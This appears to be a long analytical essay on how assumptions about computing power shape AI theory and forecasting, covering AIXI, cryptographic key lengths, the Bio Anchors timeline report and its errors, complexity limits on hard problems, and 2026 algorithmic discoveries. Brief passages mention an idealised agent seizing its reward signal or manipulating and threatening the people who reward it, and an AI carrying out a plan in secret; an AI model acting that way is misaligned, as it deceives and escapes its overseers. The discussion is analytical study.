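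That catches missing definitions but not wrong predictions about a fully defined program. Alignment researchers value AIXI partly because its definition is so exact that nobody can escape an awkward consequence by claiming to have meant something else. Their usual example is that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal. Hutter expected sufficiently intelligent agents to manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, but thought AIXI would probably resist tampering with the signal directly, because this was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. These conflicting predictions are about the same formula, and nobody can test them by running it.

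A real agent might behave differently from an ideal one with unlimited computing power. If the ideal agent can't solve a problem, a real one can't either, but this doesn't tell us what a real agent will choose to do. Defenders of the ideal reply that early chess programs had odd habits, while modern ones mostly just make good moves, so the ideal may describe powerful agents better than weak ones. That is plausible for chess, where the rules fix the goal, but less clear for an agent that acquired its goals in training.

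Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove the difficulty that the researcher wants to study. Shannon imagines a chess game between two players of unlimited intellect. They look at the pieces, and then one of them resigns or offers a draw. For these players the slightest winning advantage is as good as checkmate, so they don't need the scoring system that a real chess program needed.

RSA encryption is another example. Anyone who can find the prime factors of a public number can read the secret message, so Hutter points out that decryption is easy for AIXI. The public number already determines its factors, so AIXI has almost nothing to learn. The theory counts the interactions an agent needs and ignores calculation time, although Hutter accepts that in practice the calculation would take far too long. You could use AIXI to study how fast an ideal agent learns, but not how secure RSA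 is.

The same problem comes up in alignment when an agent builds a more capable successor and needs to be confident that it will keep the agent's goals. If the agent uses unlimited computing power to simulate the successor exactly, it must be larger than the successor, which excludes the case that matters, where the successor is stronger. The defenders advise stating what the assumption left out and making it a new requirement. Here, the agent must be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. They regard it as a warning sign if a paper was too easy to write.

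Besides unlimited computing power, AIXI assumes that the agent and its environment affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations, so the definition leaves out anything that could damage or alter the agent itself. Adding a term to the formula for "effects on the agent's own hardware" achieves nothing until you specify how to calculate it. Hutter makes the related point that a robot needs some built-in habits, however good it is at learning, because it may work perfectly until its battery runs flat, and by then it is too late to learn about recharging.

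### Preparing for a stronger opponent than you expect

Security engineers have a different reason to assume more computing power than anyone has. They need to protect against attackers they know little about, and a cipher that withstands a powerful attacker will also withstand a weaker one using the same methods. Cryptographers can therefore choose a key length to resist an attacker at the limits of physics. At one such limit, Bremermann's limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes but would need about 10^72 years for 512 bits. Designers can overestimate the attacker in this way because the longer key adds comparatively little to the work of encryption.

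Even they assume enormous but not unlimited computing power, because unlimited power would let an attacker try every possible key, however long. The shifted-letter cipher in the previous section is an exception, since it is safe even against a computer with unlimited power.

Some writers on AI safety want similarly generous assumptions about a hostile AI because it may find a method that nobody has thought of. For example, a cipher may be secure on paper but leak its key through small differences in how long the computer takes to run it.

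Generous assumptions make sense in design as long as they have a limit. No defence works against an adversary who can do anything, so assuming such an adversary gives no reason to prefer one defence to another. A defender also can't prepare for everything that has some chance of happening. For example, Shannon estimated that a player moving at random would have about a 10^-75 chance of beating the chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik.

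A rough calculation shows why designing a defence differs from forecasting whether it will fail. Suppose a longer key would cost a company $1,000, and a break-in that only the longer key could prevent would cost it $100 million. The longer key is then worth buying if the chance of such a break-in is greater than 1 in 100,000, so the company can buy it without expecting a break-in. If the longer key cost $50 million instead, the company would need a realistic forecast to know whether the chance was above one half.

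Predicting that a stronger opponent will win doesn't require assuming that the opponent has unlimited computing power. A club chess player can expect to lose to the world champion, even though the champion examines only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. That prediction rests on the champion's results against other strong players.

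## Forecasts built on computing budgets, and how they turned out

Some forecasters use computing power to predict when advanced AI will arrive. They estimate how much computation a human-level machine would need, then extend the trend in how much computation people can afford until it reaches that amount. The method is old enough that we can check parts of it.

### Moravec and the speed of the brain

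In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 teraops, or 10^13 operations per second. He projected that if progress continued at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. That ten-thousandfold fall in price over twenty years means the price halves every eighteen months, which is one common version of Moore's law (the observation that computer chips improve exponentially).

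People still disagree about what Moravec expected to happen next. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, for 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) also treated Moravec's forecast as a failure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the passage sounds more like a forecast of major effects sometime between 2010 and 2030. Another commenter pointed to a line in Moravec's book that puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028.

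Moravec's forecast of a date before 2010 was about hardware, and on that he did well. A single H100 chip now has a peak speed about a hundred times his figure of 10^13 operations per second. But speed alone didn't produce a humanlike machine, because his figure estimates the computing power needed to run a mind that already exists and leaves out the training compute needed to create one.

### The Bio Anchors report

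In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. The report is usually called Bio Anchors because it uses facts about biology as reference points for how much computing power transformative AI would need.

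Cotra starts, like Moravec, with the speed of the brain. A colleague, Joe Carlsmith, had put it somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and Cotra takes 10^15 as the central figure. Since human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones, Cotra supposes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. A neural network of that speed, built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The training requirement is then:

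training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the 10^16 FLOP per second, and P is the number of parameters in the network. K × P^α is the number of separate lessons the network needs, which Cotra estimates from past training runs. H is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience in each lesson. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might not get it for years.

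The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A year has about 30 million seconds, so year-long lessons cost about 30 million times as much as one-second lessons. That is why the same brain-sized network might need 10^31 FLOP or 10^38. Cotra treats short, medium and long horizons as three separate hypotheses and adds three others:

| Hypothesis | Where the estimate comes from | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
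| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation over 32 years (10^24), times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The formula above | about 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula above | between the short and long cases | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The formula above | about 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | The formula, with one parameter per byte of human DNA and a horizon of years | about 10^33 | 10% |
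| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | about 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra's weights for the six estimates add up to 90 per cent. The other 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are too low, as Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to the report.

The evolution figure is the product of three numbers. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds. Scott Alexander (2022), in a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the other two factors as 10^20 animals alive at any moment and an average of 10^5 FLOP/s each. This in effect treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, on the grounds that larger animals hardly change the total. Some later accounts give 10^45 FLOP for this anchor, but Cotra's median is 10^41.

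Cotra was sceptical of the lifetime estimate because its wide uncertainty implied a large chance that a company could already have trained transformative AI for $1 billion or less. Many companies had that much money, and none had done it.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10^16, more than a century of the world's economic output. According to Alexander, Cotra expected three trends to close the gap between cost and budget. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of GDP. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.

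A rough estimate of those trends' combined effect between 2020 and 2052 starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $1 million at that price.

- Spending grows from $1 million to about $500 billion, a factor of 500,000.
- Computation becomes about 7,000 times cheaper.
- Algorithms become about 7,000 times more efficient.

Multiplying these gives a factor of about 2.5 × 10^13, so the budget in 2052 is about 2.5 × 10^36 effective FLOP, counted with 2020 algorithms. That falls within the range of the neural-network estimates. Cotra's full calculation, which combines all the hypotheses and their uncertainties, gives a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

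If growth is steady, the date depends on only two numbers:

years to wait = log10(requirement / present budget) / log10(yearly growth factor)

The wait in years is the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The gap from 10^23 to 10^36 is 13 orders. Growth by a factor of 2.5 × 10^13 over 32 years averages about 2.6 times a year, and log10(2.6) is about 0.42, so the wait is 13 / 0.42, or about 31 years.

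Under this formula, setting the requirement ten times too low moves the date by less than two and a half years, but if the budget grows 5.2 times a year instead of 2.6, the date comes forward by about thirteen years. Readers of Bio Anchors tended to argue about the estimates based on worms and genomes, although a modest error in the growth rate could shift the date more than a huge error in either of those.

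### Disputes over the method

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Bio Anchors adds little to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun animal evolution. This is a new form of the objection to assuming unlimited computing power, since an exponential curve with no end eventually reaches any requirement. Alexander discusses the criticism in a February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that if Moore's law does continue, the model is still useful for calculating when the computation will be available.

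The meteor comparison is a somewhat weak defence of Cotra's forecast, because the calculation includes the price of computation but not the chance of a meteor. A better defence is that cheaper hardware supplies fewer than four of the thirteen orders of magnitude in the sum above, with spending and algorithms supplying the rest. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that Cotra also limited the trends, with algorithmic gains stopping after about 45 years and price falls after about 50, so the evolution hypothesis alone doesn't reach a 50 per cent chance until about 2090. Nostalgebraist's complaint has some force for the later dates, which need most of the permitted improvement, and much less for the 2050s.

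Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that you can't predict when engineers will succeed from the resources biology uses, because engineers will use different methods. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when computers would have 20 watts of power. People could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900, mainly because they knew more. Yudkowsky also thought AI would probably arrive before Cotra's median date. Either deep learning, the current approach based on large neural networks, would succeed soon, or the many people working on AI would find something better before the 2050s.

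One answer is that a new method is a form of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had already included in a discussion that covers sudden breakthroughs as well as steady improvement. But including breakthroughs in the model doesn't establish how often they happen, and the trend in past improvements is a poor guide if the next one is of a different kind.

Carl Shulman, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. He thinks that hardware accounts for more of the progress than labour does, partly because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments, and that forecasters should therefore give hardware the most attention. Vanessa Kosoy doubted this, asking whether the old chess-style search methods could match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human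 go players, with any reasonable advantage in computing power, and whether a simple scripted chatbot could compete with GPT-3.

Chess results from Christiano compare the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more by this measure. Software looks far more important if the target is the 2015 level of play, because the old program basically can't play that well even on a faster computer. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on whether the target is old or new, a problem that later turned out to affect Bio Anchors too.

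In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defends a weaker claim than the report's own forecast. He concedes that computing power is probably not the only obstacle and that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way the calculation supposes. Training data might be hard to get, or a breakthrough might make the huge training runs unnecessary. He still thinks the calculation limits what one can reasonably believe. By 2060 there would be enough computation for almost any training run that seems necessary, and researchers would have had forty years to solve the other problems, so he gives transformative AI an even chance by then. He gives it at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036, and says he would have trouble understanding anyone whose estimate for that date was below 10 per cent or above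 50.

Yudkowsky also compared Bio Anchors with earlier forecasts from biology and cited "Platt's law", the joke that experts always expect human-level AI in about thirty years. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that this comparison does little to undermine the report. That seems fair, since a suspiciously familiar answer isn't evidence of a particular mistake. It is still a reason to look for one, especially when so many of the inputs are guesses.

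### How the inputs turned out

It is too early to judge a forecast for 2052, but we can check the growth rates behind it. The most thorough check concerns Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a successor to Bio Anchors. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI systems do some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. In this framework, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging the current kind of AI model, not by discovering a new kind. Davidson's median requirement was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the median date was 2043.

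In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using measurements by Epoch AI. Alexander's retrospective applies the results to both Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines physical computation with algorithmic progress, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year; physical computation contributed a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.0. Physical computation alone therefore grew as fast as they had expected the two to grow together.

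The forecasts came close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive given that they predate most of the boom in data centres. They made a smaller mistake in leaving out the lengthening of training runs. Their large mistake was to put algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year when it was nearer 200 per cent. Over six years, 30 per cent a year compounds to an improvement of about 5 times, and 200 per cent to about 730 times.

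The dates below come from applying the formula to some of Cotra's requirements. They assume steady growth from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, which is a simplification because spending growth slows in Cotra's forecast.

| Requirement (FLOP, with 2020 algorithms) | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime, 10^27 | 2027 | 2024 |
| Short horizon, 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
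| Davidson's median, 10^36 | 2043 | 2033 |
| Long horizon, 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution, 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, estimates of the required computation that differ by fourteen orders of magnitude give dates thirteen years apart. The table also provides a small test of the anchors. If Epoch AI's growth rates are right, the best models passed the lifetime estimate around 2024 without transforming the economy. This doesn't refute the estimate, because Cotra's distribution for it was very wide, but it supports the low weight she gave it.

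Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, which together gave AGI in 2030, though Alexander mentions only the first. That change corrected the annual growth of effective compute, which Crox put at about 12 times observed against 2.5 expected, and it moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from lowering the requirement to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. To get this figure, Crox estimated that the AI of late 2024 could automate between 1 and 10 per cent of the tasks in AI research, took 2.5 per cent as a central figure, and used Davidson's assumptions about how much more effective compute it takes to get from there to 100 per cent. The best models then stood at about 10^27 FLOP, leaving a gap of a little over five orders of magnitude, or about five years at the new growth rate.

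About half of the correction therefore comes from measured trends and half from a judgement that Crox admits is hard to ground in data. The date of about 2030 is another forecast. Many people in AI now expect a similar date, but this is weak support because they have seen the same trends.

Cotra took the pace of algorithmic progress mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained well-known image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The last of these networks needed one forty-fourth as much computation as AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a system nobody has built yet.

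This adjustment explains only part of the error. Halving every sixteen months is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, so Cotra's estimate would have been far below 3.0 even without the adjustment. Alexander blames the choice of target. Later research found that measured rates of improvement can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where people have already made most of the obvious improvements, and hard ones. AlexNet's level of performance was an easy target by 2019, much as 1995-level chess was for later programs.

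Cotra acknowledged this weakness in a passage that the retrospective quotes: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Cotra added that no other main component had received less time. When releasing the draft, Cotra also warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many of the inputs were still loose. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* observed in 2022 that most of the effort had gone into estimating the compute requirement, which still spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra spent time on the wrong things, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

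Testing the model's sensitivity could have exposed the problem, especially by changing one input at a time. In 2022, Alexander changed the weights, the spending limit, economic growth, the price trend and the algorithmic trend all at once. The changes partly cancelled out, because faster algorithms bring the date forward while lower spending and slower price falls push it back. The median therefore moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which seemed reassuring.

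Alexander argued in 2026 that Cotra's method was largely sound but that one bad parameter made its answer wrong. In his view, Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner but wrong about the reason, because deep learning had advanced faster than Cotra thought, without a new paradigm. He also says that the highest and lowest of the odd anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

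A reply on the forum LessWrong rejects most of this defence. It argues that multiplying several rough estimates can work if each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors tend to offset each other, but if one estimate has no connection with reality, neither does the product. Averaging several methods has the same weakness. If an economist forecast 2.5 per cent growth by averaging in the Second Coming at one end and a gift of alien technology at the other, the extremes might cancel, but there would still be reason to doubt the economist's judgement. On this view, the nematodes should have raised doubts about the whole procedure.

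The reply also argues that the method did change. Around 2024, developers began to get much better results by letting models do more computation while answering a question. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier steps from one GPT model to the next had each taken about a hundred times more. The critic says this is exactly what Yudkowsky had predicted, a new technique that upset the relationship Cotra was relying on. A commenter objected that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so the technique can't replace larger training runs for long.

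Whether to call this a new paradigm is partly a question of definition, but the critic has a point about the model, because Cotra states the requirement entirely in training compute and part of the recent progress came from inference compute. Alexander concedes that the technique changed the slope of another trend, the length of task that AI can complete, but thinks the change is too small to explain an error of two decades. That seems right, given how much the growth rate matters in the formula.

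Alexander also argues that the short-horizon hypothesis has been ruled out because AI can now handle tasks of several hours. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each training example, not the time a person would need to finish the task. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do hours of work, which is, if anything, evidence that short training examples can teach a model to do long tasks.

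Cotra's bound on computing power seems to have put AI too late, although forecasters usually adopt such bounds to avoid promising too much. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now sees among forecasters, and Cotra moved Cotra's own median to 2040 in 2022. Karnofsky's minimum of 10 per cent for 2036 has held up, but many people who follow the field now put the chance above the maximum of 50 per cent. Two years after the report came out, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research identified one cause of the overconfidence. Cotra gave the computing requirement a very wide range but entered the price trend and the algorithmic trend as single numbers, so the model treated the input that Cotra had studied least as certain.

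## Whether more computing power overcomes hard problems

Forecasts like Cotra's treat a lack of computing power as temporary, because budgets keep growing. Some critics reply that for many problems, the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that a bigger computer barely helps. Whether they are right depends on how fast the work grows and whether anyone needs an exact answer to every case.

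### What a thousandfold larger computer buys

Suppose that a method takes c × N^k steps on a problem of size N, where c is a constant that depends on the program and the machine. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle a larger size M:

c × M^k = 1000 × c × N^k, so M = 1000^(1/k) × N

If the work is c × 2^N instead, then 2^M = 1000 × 2^N, and M is larger than N by log2(1000), or about ten units. The constant c cancels out both times, so a more efficient program lets you start from a larger problem but doesn't change these gains.

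| Growth of the work | Gain from 1,000 times the computing power | New limit, if the old one was 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | 1,000 times the size | 50,000 |
| N^2 | 32 times | about 1,600 |
| N^3 | 10 times | 500 |
| N^4 | 5.6 times | about 280 |
| 2^N | 10 more units | 60 |

The physical computation used in leading training runs has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year, as the previous section reported. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about five and a half years. For a problem that takes 2^N steps, this growth raises the largest solvable N by less than two a year.

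### The band gap of a crystal

The computational physicist titotal illustrates this with a standard calculation in materials science. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. The band gap follows from Schrödinger's equation, which physicists can't solve exactly for a real crystal.

The electrons in an atom or molecule all affect one another, so the exact solution, or wavefunction, needs a separate number for every combination of their positions. On a coarse grid with ten points in each of three directions, one electron has 10^3 possible positions, and N electrons have 10^(3N) combinations. The basic unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Just storing its wavefunction would take 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.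 Each additional electron multiplies the total by a thousand, so a computer with a thousand times more memory could handle only one more electron.

Physicists use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), works with the overall density of the electrons rather than tracking every combination. For N electrons, the work grows as N^3 in a simple version of DFT called LDA and as N^4 in a more accurate method called GW. titotal assumes that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core supercomputer, and that both methods have the same constant factor, to keep the comparison simple.

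| Electrons | LDA, growing as N^3 | GW, growing as N^4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

LDA and GW both run in polynomial time, which theorists count as efficient, but both become unusable well before the simulated material is large enough to see. More computing power lets either method simulate a larger crystal, but the error stays roughly the same. LDA often puts the band gap at half its true value or less. In the comparison that titotal cites, GW was accurate for some materials but missed by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. According to titotal, no current technique is guaranteed to calculate any given material's band gap to within 1 per cent.

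titotal argues from this that even a superintelligent AI would face a hard mathematical limit on the accuracy it could reach in a given time. Some such limit must exist, but nobody knows where it is, and the table gives only the cost of two methods that people happen to have invented. A commenter who used to work in experimental physics doubted that theorists would still be using GW after another century. titotal doesn't rule out help from machine learning, and thinks that quantum computers might eventually make some of these problems tractable.

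A rough answer is often good enough. Researchers looking for a new material start with thousands of candidates, discard perhaps 90 per cent of them using a rough calculation that needs little computing power, apply better calculations to the rest, and then make and measure the remaining few in a laboratory. titotal accepts this but points out that experiments take time, so a plan that needs them can't be finished in a few days. If an AI were carrying out the plan in secret, each experiment would also give people a chance to notice.

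### What AlphaFold shows

Another commenter cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The exact equations for a folding protein are as unmanageable as those for a crystal, and older approximations were not very accurate. AlphaFold, a neural network trained on known protein structures, did far better. This is strong evidence against assuming that a task is hopeless because the exact calculation is unmanageable.

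AlphaFold's success is weaker evidence that any other particular task has a shortcut. AlphaFold learned from a large stock of known protein shapes, whereas machine-learning programs for crystals often learn from density functional theory (DFT) calculations and so inherit DFT's errors. Living things need proteins that fold reliably, so evolution has selected sequences whose folding is manageable. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, which may make it less reliable on invented sequences. Nobody has solved the folding problem for every possible chain, and proteins sometimes misfold even in living cells, as prions do.

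titotal's own answer was that AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent accuracy, which is impressive but comparable with DFT and far from 99.9. On this view, it showed that the attainable accuracy for one problem was higher than people had thought. Band gaps may be less promising, because physicists already work from the exact equation, while the rules for folding were partly guesswork that a machine could improve on.

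### Naam's argument against runaway self-improvement

In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, the writer Ramez Naam uses protein folding and chemistry to judge how hard it would be for an AI to keep improving itself. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the field's problems are still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Naam thinks designing minds is probably similar. If so, an AI that improves itself will find each improvement harder than the last, and its progress will fizzle out.

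Naam's example assumes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design an AI only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 per cent of the first AI's level. The obvious objection is that the first AI could match its own level by copying itself.

In a better version of the argument, research adds up over time. Suppose that reaching ability I takes a total of I^k units of research, and that an AI with ability I does research at a rate proportional to I. If k is 1, ability grows exponentially. If k is 2, it rises by the same amount every year, and if k is 3, it grows only as the square root of time. Naam is therefore right that, on fixed hardware, there is no explosion if difficulty rises steeply enough. But Naam's figures leave out the new hardware that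 the rest of the industry supplies each year. If the number of machines doing the research doubles every year, ability also doubles every year for k = 2, and grows by 41 per cent a year for k = 3.

The most detailed reply is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern reconstructs arguments like Naam's as a chain of steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. According to these arguments, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, and people can solve hard tasks only when they are small. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, earn slightly more, and have little more effect on the world in the long run.

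The claim that most important tasks are hard usually relies on worst-case results, which apply to the hardest inputs and often only to finding the exact best answer. The standard example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city and returns home. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers have found the shortest route for a problem of that size. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. One fast method guarantees only that its route is at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, a margin about a thousand times larger.

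SAT, the general form of the 3SAT puzzle described in the first section, follows the same pattern. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper in which a planning program solved a case with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, although trying every setting would have taken 2^20,000,000 trials. In Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams says that people solve SAT "all the time in practice" and use it to verify other systems, but that nobody knows how to do significantly better than 2^n in the worst case.

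Gwern lists other ways round a hard problem. People can use a specialised method that relies on facts about the input that a general method doesn't use, or a randomised method if they can accept a tiny chance of error. They can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker can do its job well enough once somebody has put barcodes on the floor.

In October 2026 OpenAI asked a single model to attempt about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with one prompt each. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and later withdrew three, and that each solution took an average of three hours of computation. Most of the problems went unsolved, at least at that level of effort. Finding proofs by brute force looked hopeless in an earlier section, but the size of the exhaustive search did not predict which problems the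 model would fail to solve.

Gwern also argues that two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently, because complexity theory leaves out constant factors. Better code and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude. Gwern thinks this is enough to double the size of problem it can handle, or to increase it tenfold or more. That holds for polynomial methods, but an exact 2^N search that already reaches N = 64 would need 1.8 × 10^19 times as much computing power to double N, so in such cases the agent needs one of the shortcuts above.

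Gwern also argues that a small advantage can bring a large reward. In 2016 the best chess program had an Elo rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882. The Elo formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game against him and about a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Small advantages can also compound, as when a company reinvests its profits, and someone who builds a capable AI can run many copies of it. But most of Gwern's examples are contests in which a narrow lead wins the whole prize. In other tasks, such as weather forecasting, a small improvement may bring only a small benefit.

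The comparison with animals is more persuasive. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever, so extra neurons apparently bring diminishing returns. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, so neuron count can't be the whole explanation.

Together, these replies show that "AI will never matter much" doesn't follow from "most problems are hard", but they don't provide a forecast. Gwern concedes that anyone who wants to argue that an AI's abilities are limited would have to link the performance of particular methods to particular tasks, and those tasks to their economic or military results.

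### Proofs, conjectures and the new algorithms of 2026

People call problems hard on evidence that varies widely in strength. Often they mean only that the best known method is slow, which could change suddenly if someone finds a faster one. Sometimes experts conjecture that no fast method exists, and occasionally someone has proved it.

Nobody has proved that RSA encryption is hard to break. Experts believe it is because decades of attempts have produced no fast method for ordinary computers. The limit on winning at noughts and crosses, however, is a theorem, since anyone can list all the games and confirm that careful play never loses. A commenter on titotal's post treated the two limits as the same, arguing that nobody can beat mathematics, so a superintelligence won't break RSA or beat you at noughts and crosses.

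Strong proofs of difficulty are rare. Until late 2026, the known lower bounds for general circuits on natural problems grew only in proportion to input size, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University then noticed a stronger bound in a long OpenAI preprint. Specialists have yet to confirm the proof, but if it is correct, checking a list of n items for duplicates takes at least n × (log n)^a logic gates, for some positive a. Williams said the problem had been "almost a black hole for research" since the early 1970s. The new bound rises only slightly faster than n, whereas the security of an n-bit cipher depends on the belief that breaking it takes something like 2^n steps.

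Even a proven lower bound applies only to methods of a certain type. A program that sorts a list of n items by comparing them two at a time needs about n log n comparisons, but a program that sorts numbers digit by digit makes no such comparisons and can finish in time roughly proportional to n. Anyone who relies on a lower bound should therefore check that a rival has to use the type of method the bound covers.

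3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and its textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades without a real improvement, researchers adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

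For a billion numbers, the improvement from n² to n^1.9992 divides the work by n^0.0008, or about 1.017, which saves less than 2 per cent. Halving the work would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. These figures ignore the constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. They think the exponents can probably come down further, but nobody will replace the textbook methods with this one.

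How the result came about matters more for forecasting. 3SUM and APSP both reduce to a third problem, which amounts to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Researchers had developed these reductions to show that the third problem must be hard too. Claude modified a method from 1982 to skip the steps needed only for unwanted entries, which made the third problem easier. The same reductions then gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and dozens of related problems. Many beliefs that such problems were hard rested on the same few hypotheses, so a single discovery could overturn them together. For some other problems, such as finding three points in a line among n points in a plane, the discovery gives no faster method but removes the main evidence that none exists.

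The hypotheses about SAT have held up better. The new algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis take time 2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n)), where c is an unstated constant. If c were 1, the exponent for a million variables would still be about 0.97n, hardly any saving over trying every assignment. Brunner and colleagues show that an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, is still plausible and can replace the refuted one in most results that relied on it, although the running times those results rule out are now very slightly faster. Majdoddin notes that OpenAI's main algorithm is ordinary exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than about 2^(10 billion) variables.

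OpenAI's results on basic arithmetic look more useful on paper:

| Problem | Older method | Method of 2026 | Gain, ignoring constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | under 2 per cent for a billion numbers |
| APSP | n³ | n^2.9995 | under 1 per cent for a million points |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n √(log n) | about 5 times for a billion samples |
| Matrix multiplication | n³ (textbook) | n^2.25 | 1,000 times for grids of side 10,000 |

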